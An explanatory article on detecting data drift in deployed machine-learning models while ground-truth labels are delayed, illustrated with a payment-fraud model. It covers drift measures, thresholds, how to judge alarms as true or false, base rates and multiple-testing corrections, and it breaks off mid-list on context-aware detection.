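# Checking data-drift alarms on deployed machine-learning models when labels are missing

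## How a drift alarm is raised while labels are missing

Data drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives. The model has learned a rule from past examples, and that rule can stop fitting when new cases no longer resemble them. Many organisations therefore run a monitoring system that compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Comparing the model's predictions with the correct answers would test its performance more directly, but those answers often arrive late or never. So engineers use changes in the data as a stand-in for changes in performance, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of 136 studies.

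Suppose a payment company uses a model to detect fraud. The model's inputs for each card payment include the amount, the country, the type of shop and the number of payments the card has made in the past hour. Its output is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The company holds payments that score above 0.80 and lets the rest through. Its engineers built the model from last year's payments, whose outcomes they knew, and then deployed it on live payments.

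The ground-truth label of a payment is its correct classification as fraud or not fraud. The label delay is the time between the model's prediction and the arrival of that label. In online trade, a common fraud label is the chargeback, in which the card-issuing bank returns the money to the cardholder. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study that used Microsoft's e-commerce data, attributes the delay to cardholders, who have to notice the misuse and then file a dispute.

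How long this takes varies a good deal. In the system that Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, operators had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days. Some unsuspected frauds were discovered only when cardholders reported them weeks later. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, report longer delays at the payment firm Ant International. Of the fraud labels received by late October for payments made in April and May 2026, 65.5% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 98.3% within 120. These percentages exclude frauds still unreported in October, so the real delays are probably a little longer.

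Labels for legitimate payments are delayed too. Nobody confirms that a payment was in order, so the company counts it as legitimate once enough time has passed without a complaint. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval before the labels arrive the blind period.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution describes how often each value occurs. For example, 60% of payments might be under 50 euros and 30% between 50 and 200. X stands for the inputs of a payment and Y for its label. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the share of fraud among payments with the same inputs, which the fraud model tries to estimate. The product of the two is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). It also equals P(Y) · P(X|Y), where P(X|Y) describes the inputs of fraudulent and legitimate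 payments separately.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In December, for example, customers spend more, buy later at night and use shops that are new to them. A 400-euro purchase at midnight is as likely to be fraud as it was in October, but there are more such purchases. The model's error can still rise, for instance if it was trained on few midnight purchases.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a gang buys stolen card numbers, and fraud rises from 0.2% to 0.6% of all payments. The gang uses the same methods as earlier card thieves, so fraudulent payments look the same as before. Fraud has tripled, but the input distribution barely changes, because no type of payment can gain or lose more than 0.4 percentage points of the traffic. Solozobov lists this kind of shift as only partially observable without labels.

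In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose thieves notice that small supermarket payments in the early evening go through unchecked, and start making them. One in fifty of these payments, which the model used to score correctly as safe, is now fraudulent. If the overall mix of payments stays the same, comparing inputs cannot reveal the change.

Papers use different names for types of drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(Y|X) real drift. Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, which may occur with or without a change in the true labels.

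### From two windows to an alarm

Monitoring starts with choosing two sets of records. The reference window holds earlier payments and represents normal conditions. The target window holds the recent payments being tested, often from the last day or week. A shorter target window leads to an earlier alarm but contains fewer payments, so its histogram is rougher.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference either held-out test data or an earlier period for which labels have arrived and the model performed acceptably. If labels arrive as slowly as they do at Ant International, that period is three or four months back. A fraud team that compares June with February will therefore also detect seasonal differences.

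Hinder and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reference window. A fixed window stays in place until somebody resets it, a growing window keeps its starting date and takes in new records, and a sliding window moves forward at constant length. A sliding window can miss gradual drift. If fraud scores rise slightly every week, the scores in the reference window rise too and may never differ enough from the target to raise an alarm.

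The system computes a drift signal, a number that measures how much the target window differs from the reference window. When the signal crosses a threshold, the system raises a drift alarm. Many detectors first convert the number into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. Commercial tools follow the same sequence. *MLPERF06-BP03 Evaluate data drift*, a guidance page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, recommends setting a baseline, choosing a measure, fixing a threshold and connecting it to an alert. The customer chooses the threshold and has to balance sensitivity to meaningful changes against false alarms.

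### The common drift measures

The population stability index (PSI) is something of an industry standard in credit scoring, where banks want a warning about a loan model before the year in which borrowers might default is over. To compute it, the analyst cuts the range of values into bins. With pⱼ as the share of reference records in bin j and qⱼ as the share of target records,

PSI = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

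where ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is positive or zero, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index equals the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction; a Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how surprising data from one distribution are to someone who expects the other.

Suppose the fraud team sorts its scores into four bins and finds these shares:

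| Score | Reference p | Target q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| above 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.099 | 0.110 |

The products add up to a PSI of 0.233. The two upper bins each gained ten percentage points of the traffic, but the top bin contributes more to the total because its share tripled while the other bin's share doubled.

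A value of 0.233 raises an alarm if the team's rule of thumb sets the threshold at 0.2, but not if it sets it at 0.25. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) quotes bands from the credit-scoring literature in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2, and Solozobov gives the same figure as typical of financial services.

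Neither convention has a statistical derivation. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that the error rates of a fixed cut-off depend on the number of bins and records, and reproduces thresholds that account for both. With ten bins and a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, the threshold is 0.338 for two windows of 100 records each and 0.034 for two windows of 1,000 records each.

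PSI also breaks down when a bin is empty in one of the windows, since the ratio then contains a zero. Analysts merge bins or drop the offending term, and both remedies are makeshift. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each window with the average of the two, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ) / 2:

JS = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ · ln(qⱼ / mⱼ)

An empty bin now contributes zero to its own window's sum. The Jensen-Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and ln 2, about 0.693. For the four bins above, it is 0.028. When two distributions are close, the divergence is roughly an eighth of the PSI, so the two measures need different thresholds.

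The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins at all. Let F(x) be the share of records with a value of x or less. The drift signal is the largest gap between the two windows' curves:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_target(x)|

In the table, 85% of the reference payments score below 0.05, but only 65% of the target payments do. This gap of 0.20 is the largest at any bin edge. The test suits amounts and scores, which have a natural order, but is poorly suited to unordered fields such as the type of shop. It also reacts to very small changes when the windows are large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers each. The p-value is 0.15%, low enough to reject stability at any usual level, but they think most practitioners would disregard the change.

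All three measures, in their usual form, look at one column of data at a time. They miss a change in how columns go together, for example when large payments and foreign payments are each as common as before but now tend to be the same payments. A classifier test can catch this. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps:

1. Take equally many records from both windows, and mark each reference record 0 and each target record 1. The marks show which window a record came from and have nothing to do with fraud.
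2. Shuffle the records and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell old records from new.
4. Compute its accuracy on the n held-out records, t = (number assigned to the right window) / n.
5. Compare t with one half, the accuracy of guessing.

If the two windows have the same distribution, the accuracy t varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n), where n is the number of held-out records. With 2,000 held-out payments, the standard deviation is about 0.011, so an accuracy of 0.53 is 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5 and would be hard to attribute to chance. The team has to remove dates and running transaction numbers first, since either would reveal which window a payment came from. Maximum mean discrepancy, which also measures drift across many columns at once, compares how similar records are to others in their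 own window with how similar they are to records in the other window.

### What an operator can watch, and what an alarm leaves open

Before the labels arrive, the fraud team can apply these measures to the inputs, the scores and the predicted classes, which here are "hold" and "let through". An input can shift a lot without affecting the model if the model gives it little weight. Scores reflect the inputs as the model weighs them, but opposite changes can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a loan portfolio in which one attribute pushes the estimated risk up and another pushes it down, so an analyst who follows only the average sees no change. Predicted classes are coarser still, so the share of held payments in the table above would have stayed the same if every change had taken place below the cut-off of 0.80.

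Some evidence favours testing the model's outputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) added artificial shifts to two standard image collections, by adding noise to pictures or removing part of a class. They then ran tests on the raw images, on compressed versions and on the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task. Tests on the classifier's outputs detected the shifts best overall. The method's theory assumes label shift, but it also worked surprisingly well on other kinds of shift. Payment tables differ from small images, and real shifts are messier than simulated ones, so these results support a fraud team testing its model's scores in addition to the inputs, not in place of them.

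PSI values well above the usual thresholds occur in practice. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit-risk assessment, compares loan data from 2007 to 2016 with later years. The PSI for revolving credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower is using, was 0.097 in 2017 and 0.331 in 2018. The study notes that such figures alone do not show that the model got worse, or what caused the change. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Leest and colleagues note that a large change, such as a failed table join that blanks out a whole group of columns, may do far less damage than a small one, such as a short lag in a single input.

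The fraud team has a PSI of 0.233, above its threshold of 0.2, and may have to wait up to four months for nearly all of the fraud labels. The cause could be Christmas shopping, a wave of stolen cards, a data feed that has begun to fill missing fields with zeros or, if the sample is small enough, chance. The team needs to find out whether the change is real and whether it matters.

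## What makes an alarm true or false

An alarm can be judged true by whether the change is real or by whether it matters. Under the distribution standard, an alarm is true if the underlying distribution of the data differs between the reference window and the target window. Under the performance standard, it is true only if the model has got worse. People use "false alarm" in both senses, often without saying which. In *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019), Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro asked data scientists who worked with payment data to rate, from 1 to 5, how sure they were that a report showed a true alarm. The question did not define "true alarm", so one rater may have looked for any unusual pattern and another for missed fraud.

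When researchers control the data, they can apply the distribution standard exactly. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the reference distribution, so any alarm was false. Benchmarks that contain a deliberate change also need a rule about timing. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), the first alarm within a set period after the change counts as a true detection, later alarms in that period count as repeated alarms, and alarms outside it count as false. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, also accept alarms up to 100 records before the change. They study models that restart learning from scratch after an alarm, and restarting shortly before a change produces much the same model as restarting shortly after.

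Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, state the performance standard as an inequality. Let R_S(f) be the expected error of the model f on data like those its engineers tested it on, and R_T(f) its expected error on the data it now receives. A shift is harmful if

R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator sets in advance. Every other shift is benign, including one that lowers the error. The operator also chooses the measure of error, and may express the tolerance as a percentage of the old error. Formal tests of the inequality need labels, or assumptions that take their place.

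### Four kinds of alarm and some hard cases

An alarm raised by chance is false under both standards, because the distribution has not changed, and one raised by a harmful shift is true under both. An alarm raised by a benign shift is true under one standard and false under the other, because the distribution has changed but the error stays within the tolerance.

A data fault is an error in how a system records or transmits data, such as a field that goes missing after a software update. Evidently AI's *My data drifted. What's next?* (2021), a guide from a maker of monitoring software, describes a bug that stops a company from logging users in some locations. The shares of all other locations then rise, although no user has moved. The guide calls this "a data quality problem disguised as data drift" and advises repairing the data, since retraining would not help. Such an alarm is true under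 the distribution standard because the recorded data did change. Under the performance standard, it depends on where the fault lies. If the empty fields reach the fraud model, its error may rise steeply, but a fault in the copy that the monitoring system reads does not affect the model.

Some events are harder to classify. Suppose 200 of the company's 100,000 payments on a normal day are fraudulent. The model holds 140 of these and misses 60, and it wrongly holds 60 legitimate payments. These 120 errors give an error rate of 0.12%, and the team tolerates a rise of 0.04 percentage points.

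| Event | Overall error | Distribution standard | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot sale | 0.29% | true | true |
| Attack that the model blocks | 0.12% | true | false |
| Two effects that cancel | 0.12% | true | false |
| Model improves | 0.09% | true | false |

Pinto and colleagues mention hot sales as a source of alarms in fraud detection. Suppose a shop discounts a new games console, which brings 10,000 extra legitimate payments in quick succession. The model gives them high scores and holds 200 of them, bringing its total to 320 errors in 110,000 payments. The shift is harmful if the team counts all errors, but benign if it counts only the share of fraud that gets through, which is still 60 out of 200.

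In the blocked attack, thieves send 2,000 payments of a kind the model can detect, and it holds every one. The error rate falls slightly, from 0.120% to 0.118%. But the number of held payments rises from 200 to 2,200, and Pinto and colleagues point out that such an attack may overload the system.

To see how effects cancel, it helps to split the change in average error as Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) do in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*:

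change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's average errors on a given kind of input before and after the shift, while E₀ and E₁ average over the old and new mix of inputs. The bracket measures the effect of the new mix, and the last term measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels. Suppose 60% of payments arrive by day, with an error rate of 0.04%, and 40% by night, with an error rate of 0.24%. The average is 0.12%. If the daytime share rises to 80%, the average falls by 0.04 percentage points to 0.08%. But if thieves also find a method that works by day, and the daytime error rate rises to 0.09%, that adds 0.04 points (0.8 × 0.05). The average is then 0.12% again, although the model's error rate on daytime payments has more than doubled.

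A shift in the data can lower a model's error rate. Suppose a model makes 120 errors a day on 100,000 payments. A chain of shops whose payments it misclassifies more often than most then moves to a competitor, taking away 10,000 payments and 40 errors a day. That leaves 80 errors in 90,000 payments. Podkopaev and Ramdas would class the shift as benign, though the company would surely want to know that it had lost a tenth of its traffic.

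### The argument for judging alarms by performance

The software company NannyML has argued that an alarm without a loss of performance is false. Its reasoning, in NannyML's *Don't let yourself be fooled by data drift* (2023), comes down to four steps:

1. An organisation monitors a model to learn whether it still performs well enough.
2. A drift alarm is therefore a warning that performance has fallen.
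3. Data often change without a fall in performance.
4. An alarm that follows such a change warns of something that has not happened, so it is false.

NannyML concludes that teams should monitor estimates of performance and use drift measures only to find the cause of a decline. It develops software that produces such estimates, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

To support step 3, NannyML trained a model to predict electricity consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. The data consist of 52,417 records, one for every ten minutes of 2017. NannyML trained the model on data from January to mid-October, used the next six weeks as the reference period, and treated December as live data. Temperature and humidity, the model's two most influential inputs, raised alarms in December, but the model's average error stayed below the limit, so NannyML counted these alarms as false.

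The experiment shows that a large change in important inputs can be benign. But it is a fairly easy case, because the model had already learned from January and February data, which included the cold weather missing from the autumn reference window. A 2026 experiment cited by Vaquet and Hinder gives broader support, since drift raised model error only slightly on the real-world data sets tested.

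Step 2 is more doubtful. A PSI of 0.233 measures a difference between two histograms, and it is a warning about performance only if the team treats it as one. NannyML's later article *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?* describes alarms without a performance loss as not relevant, which is a weaker claim than calling them false and easier to defend.

One objection to the performance standard is that an average can hide harm to a subgroup. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The difference may not matter clinically overall but may still hide a serious decline for some patients. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a drift affecting women under 36 who work in the private sector. The model's performance changes a lot for this group but barely changes overall. This objection makes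 the standard stricter but doesn't overturn it, because a defender can reply that the operator should measure error by group. Singh and colleagues do this by setting a minimum group size and a tolerance, then testing whether performance declines by more than the tolerance in any group of at least that size.

The standard is harder to apply when its chosen measure cannot register a change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. They used a classifier that looked for 14 pathologies. Its average AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a pathology above those without, stayed stable through the first wave. A drift detector that used both the images and the classifier's outputs raised an alarm after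 some delay. The alarm was false if judged by average AUROC, but COVID-19 was not among the 14 pathologies, so that score did not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease.

Changes in workload matter too. In the blocked attack, the company needs more people to review held payments even though the model is as accurate as before.

Drift alarms are also useful as early warnings, because performance can't be measured until labels arrive. Kore and colleagues suggest that hospitals use the alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. They also describe how a performance figure can go out of date. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women every month, and finds that 9.2% are wrong. If the patients become 90% women, the true figure rises to 18.8%, but a sample with the old quotas still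 yields 9.2%. A drift alarm would then be correct even though measured performance had not changed.

Experiments give some support to NannyML's concern that alarms without consequences do damage. Vaquet and Hinder generated 500 artificial data streams from each of four sources, with one abrupt change per stream, and reset the model at every alarm. In 26 of 36 combinations of model, detector and data source, more false alarms were associated with higher error. On the source with the mildest change, models reset after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning without a reset. Labels arrived immediately in these experiments and the reset was automatic, so a team that investigates before retraining would avoid most of this added error, though investigating takes staff time.

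Even a real loss of accuracy does not mean that retraining will help. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, show that a model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, for instance when cases become harder to tell apart. Retraining cannot reverse a loss of that kind. It seems clearest to reserve "false" for chance alarms and to call a real but tolerable change a "benign shift", because they need different responses. A team might raise the threshold after repeated chance alarms, but it may need a new reference window after a benign shift.

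### The Window Dilemma

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) criticize the distribution standard, arguing that drift detection is ill-posed because every record may come from its own distribution. A detector cannot observe these distributions, so it compares two windows of records, one on either side of a dividing point. The windows represent the start and end of the period well only if the dividing point is in the right place, and finding that place requires knowing the underlying process. A detection therefore shows only that the chosen windows appear to differ. Usually nobody can verify later that the distribution changed, because live data carry no record of when it did. Better accuracy after retraining is weak evidence of drift, since training on recent data often helps even without it.

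Their example is a single quantity with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. An analyst who cuts the period in half finds averages of roughly 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of 5, although the mean rose by 10. In a steady climb, the two averages differ by half the total rise wherever the cut falls. The example shows that comparing windows can misstate the size of a change, but it does not show a false detection, because the mean really did change across every cut.

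The survey by Hinder and colleagues defines drift as a property of the process that generates the data. A process has drift if there is a nonzero probability that two randomly chosen moments have different distributions. Equivalently, it has drift if at least two time windows have different average distributions. So if the distributions behind the reference and target windows differ, the process has drift, wherever the dividing point lies. A badly placed window cannot create drift, but it can hide it, as Hinder and colleagues warn. For example, two windows of exactly one week each will look alike even if weekend payments differ greatly from weekday payments.

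What can mislead is the step from records to distributions, because two samples from the same distribution also differ a little. Hinder and colleagues deal with this in their definition of a valid detector. Let Aₙ = 1 mean that the detector raises an alarm on n records. The detector is valid for a family of processes if

lim sup (n→∞) sup P(Aₙ = 1 | no drift) < inf lim inf (n→∞) P(Aₙ = 1 | drift)

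where the supremum (sup) runs over all processes in the family without drift and the infimum (inf) over all those with drift. In words, given enough data, even the process most prone to false alarms triggers the detector less often than the drifting process that is hardest to detect. A detector that never raises an alarm fails this condition, because both sides are then zero. Under this definition the question of drift has a correct answer, and detectors can be better or worse at finding it, so the charge that the problem is ill-posed goes too far.

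The complaint about verification still holds. As Hinder and colleagues note, validity does not guarantee that any particular alarm is correct, and the number of records needed varies from stream to stream. An operator has one target window of limited size and cannot draw a second sample of last week's payments. The definition of drift is also very broad. Payments at noon differ from payments at midnight, so a live payment stream practically always has drift, and the fraud team learns nothing from being told so. It is more useful to compare two named windows and say, for example, that this week's payments come from a different distribution than February's. If the team reads its alarm this way, the dependence on windows that Gower-Winter and colleagues criticise becomes part of the question.

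Gower-Winter and colleagues still see value in drift detection, but they would like detectors to show where and how the data changed, as well as whether it did. On 11 data streams, they found that random forests retrained on a fixed schedule, without a detector, often matched or outperformed models that adapted after alarms. Those models received labels for retraining, so the result is evidence against using detectors to trigger automatic updates, but weaker evidence about monitoring while labels are missing.

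### How many alarms are true

A detector's false-alarm rate is the proportion of days without a change on which it raises an alarm. This differs from the proportion of alarms that are false, which is calculated over alarms instead of days. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes precision, the proportion of alarms that are correct, from a false-alarm rate, which it measures per unit of time.

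The two can differ greatly. Suppose a bank checks 100 models daily for 100 days, for a total of 10,000 checks. The data change on 1% of days. The detector catches 80% of these changes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No change | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are true. The other 86% are false, even though the false-alarm rate is 5%. Days without a change are so numerous that a small percentage of them outweighs nearly all the real detections. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the same figures for a medical test that screens people for mild cognitive impairment. In general,

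share of alarms that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)α)

where π is the proportion of days with a change, s the proportion of changes detected and α the false-alarm rate. If the data change on 10% of days, 64% of alarms are true, and if they change on half of all days, 94% are. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% in the original example would raise the share from 14% to 45%, but only if the detector still caught 80% of the changes, and a stricter threshold usually means missing more of them. A second check can also raise the share, provided it does not repeat the detector's mistakes.

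The fraud team does not know π, which depends on the standard. If distributions shift as constantly as Rabanser and colleagues say, π may be high under the distribution standard and low under the performance standard. Suppose the data shift on half of all days, the shift is harmful on only 1% of all days, and the detector catches harmful and benign shifts equally often. In 10,000 checks it then raises 4,250 alarms. Of these, 4,000 (94%) are true under the distribution standard and 80 (2%) under the performance standard.

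## How alarms arise when nothing has changed

The 5% false-alarm rate in the last example was an assumption. In practice, the rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 100%, depending on how many records each window holds, how many comparisons the team makes, and whether neighbouring records resemble each other.

### Small windows

Suppose the fraud team divides its scores into ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference payments, then takes 50 new payments from the same distribution. Each bin should receive five of them on average, but the count varies with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so counts of three or seven are common. A bin with seven payments adds 0.013 to the PSI, and a bin with three adds 0.020. Since no term can be negative, these random deviations add up instead of cancelling out.

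Ba sets out how large the effect is, building on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. Let B be the number of bins, n the number of reference records and m the number of target records. If nothing has changed, PSI / (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is B − 1. Therefore

expected PSI ≈ (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and a very large reference window, this gives the following values:

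| New payments | Expected PSI | Chance of a PSI above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.045 | below 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | practically zero |

The fraud team's alarm came from a PSI of 0.233, computed over four bins. If each window holds at least about 70 payments, chance produces a PSI that high less than 5% of the time. A company with 100,000 payments a day can therefore rule out a small sample as the cause, as long as its payments are independent.

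The reference window is also a sample, and a team that ignores this gets far more alarms than it planned for. Ba simulated 10,000 pairs of windows with five bins, 1,000 records in each window and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The correct formula raised alarms in 5.0% of the pairs. Leaving out the 1/n term, which treats the reference shares as exact, raised alarms in 31.6%.

du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to set thresholds by simulation, which works for any drift measure. The analyst draws m records at random according to the reference shares, computes the measure, repeats this many times, and takes the value that only 5% of the repetitions exceed. This method also treats the reference shares as exact, so it suits a reference window much larger than the target window.

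### Many comparisons

A team that tests 14 independent features every day, each at the 5% level, gets at least one alarm on 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% of the days when nothing has changed. Repeating a single test also produces false alarms. A test run daily has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days, and a test run weekly has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year.

Real features contain overlapping information, which usually lowers the first figure. For example, if the data record each amount in both euros and dollars, testing the second column adds little to testing the first. Successive days that share a small reference window are not fully independent either, because an unrepresentative reference can raise the drift signal day after day.

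The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 14 features, a p-value must fall below 0.05/14 = 0.0036 to raise an alarm. The chance of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, regardless of how the features are related, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

Correcting the threshold for multiple tests makes them miss more real drift. If a test at the 5% level detects a shift in one feature 80% of the time, and its test statistic has a normal distribution, the corrected threshold lowers the detection rate to 46%. Getting back to 80% takes 1.8 times as many records. Correcting for 30 days as well, 420 tests in all, lowers the detection rate to about 15% with the original number of records.

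Ba prefers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which misses less. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/K) · α

and flags that feature and all those before it. Suppose the three smallest of 14 p-values are 0.001, 0.006 and 0.010, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags only the first feature. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all three, since their limits are 0.0036, 0.0071 and 0.0107. If the tests are independent, the procedure keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5%. On a day when no feature has changed, every flag is false, so the chance of getting any flag at all is also at most 5%.

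### Singh's simulation of 30 quiet days

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, which Singh presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses the Adult Income data, about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Singh simulated 30 days, each with a random batch of 50 to 500 records, and ran every setting with five random seeds.

Singh compared five detectors. The PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the gap between two distributions directly, all used a 5% level. The fifth detector was a classifier test that raised an alarm when it could separate old from new records with an AUROC of at least 0.6. The table lists the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30:

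| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The PSI result at 50 records matches the theory. If each of 14 independent features has a 35% chance of raising an alarm, at least one will do so on 99.8% of days. At 100 records, the same calculation predicts about 7 alarm days, but Singh counted 29. The chi-squared approximation needs at least five expected records per bin, and columns with many rare values probably had bins with fewer. On such data, a team should expect more false alarms than the formula predicts.

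A detector that raises few false alarms is of little use if it also misses real drift. Singh made everyone in the data gradually older over ten days, with batches of 200 records. When the shift reached 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74%, the classifier test on 46% and MMD on none.

Singh's tables don't support the conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms with some loss of sensitivity. They list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction for all three detectors at all ten batch sizes, and the detection results include no corrected runs. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD each compare all columns in a single test, so they needed no correction for the number of features.

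The Kolmogorov-Smirnov counts are also suspiciously low. A single test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests should raise alarms on about 15 of those days. Singh used the software library alibi-detect, and Seldon's documentation page for this test, *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, lists the Bonferroni correction as the default. If Singh left it on, the supposedly uncorrected runs were already corrected. On columns with few distinct values, the test also raises false alarms less often than the 5% level implies, which would lower the counts too. Neither point explains the identical counts for MMD and LSDD.

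Singh drew every batch at random from the reference data, so the simulation lacks the daily cycles and the similarity between neighbouring records found in live data. The finding that PSI is unusable with small batches is still well supported, but the low false-alarm counts for the other detectors are close to a best case.

### Very large windows

Larger windows prevent the PSI's chance alarms, but they make significance tests flag trivial changes, such as the rise from 50% to 50.5% men described earlier. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a major lender may re-score millions of customers every month. When the reference share is 50%, a change of about 0.3 percentage points is significant at the 5% level in a sample of 100,000, and a change of about 0.03 points is significant in a sample of 10 million. These changes are real, but the alarms they trigger waste as much of the team's time as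 chance alarms do.

Ba's calibrated thresholds also have this weakness. With ten bins and 100,000 records in each window, the 5% threshold is a PSI of 0.0003. The old rule of thumb works better here because differences this small don't trigger an alarm.

du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using an effect size, which measures how large a change is regardless of the number of records. With pⱼ and qⱼ again as the reference and target shares of bin j,

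γⱼ = |qⱼ − pⱼ| / √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

They average these values across bins, weighting each by its reference share, and treat a result above 0.1 as practically significant. The rise to 50.5% men scores only 0.01, while the fraud team's four-bin table scores 0.27. The 0.1 limit is another rule of thumb, based on a few simulated loan portfolios, but it can usefully supplement a p-value. Requiring both a small p-value and a sizeable effect protects a team against alarms caused by chance or by trivial changes.

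### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose 60% of payments arrive during the day, and 95% of daytime payments and 60% of night-time payments score below 0.05. Then 81% of all payments score below 0.05. If the target window holds only last night's payments, the PSI against the full reference is 0.22, even with just two bins, and the alarm goes off every night.

The two windows do have different distributions, so this is not strictly a chance alarm. But last night's payments look like those of any other night.

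The simplest remedy is to match the windows, comparing Monday night with earlier Monday nights and December with last December. However, matching leaves less reference data for each comparison. A reference window of 16,800 payments spread evenly over the 168 hours of a week has only 100 for any one hour. With ten bins and 100 new payments, the expected PSI rises from 0.09 against the full reference to 0.18 against the matched one, so matching too finely removes seasonal alarms but causes more alarms by chance.

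Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, offer a more flexible method. The operator names a context, such as the time of day or the weather, that may vary freely between windows. The detector then tests whether records with the same context still have the same distribution. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the new records, for instance a quarter, and note their contexts.
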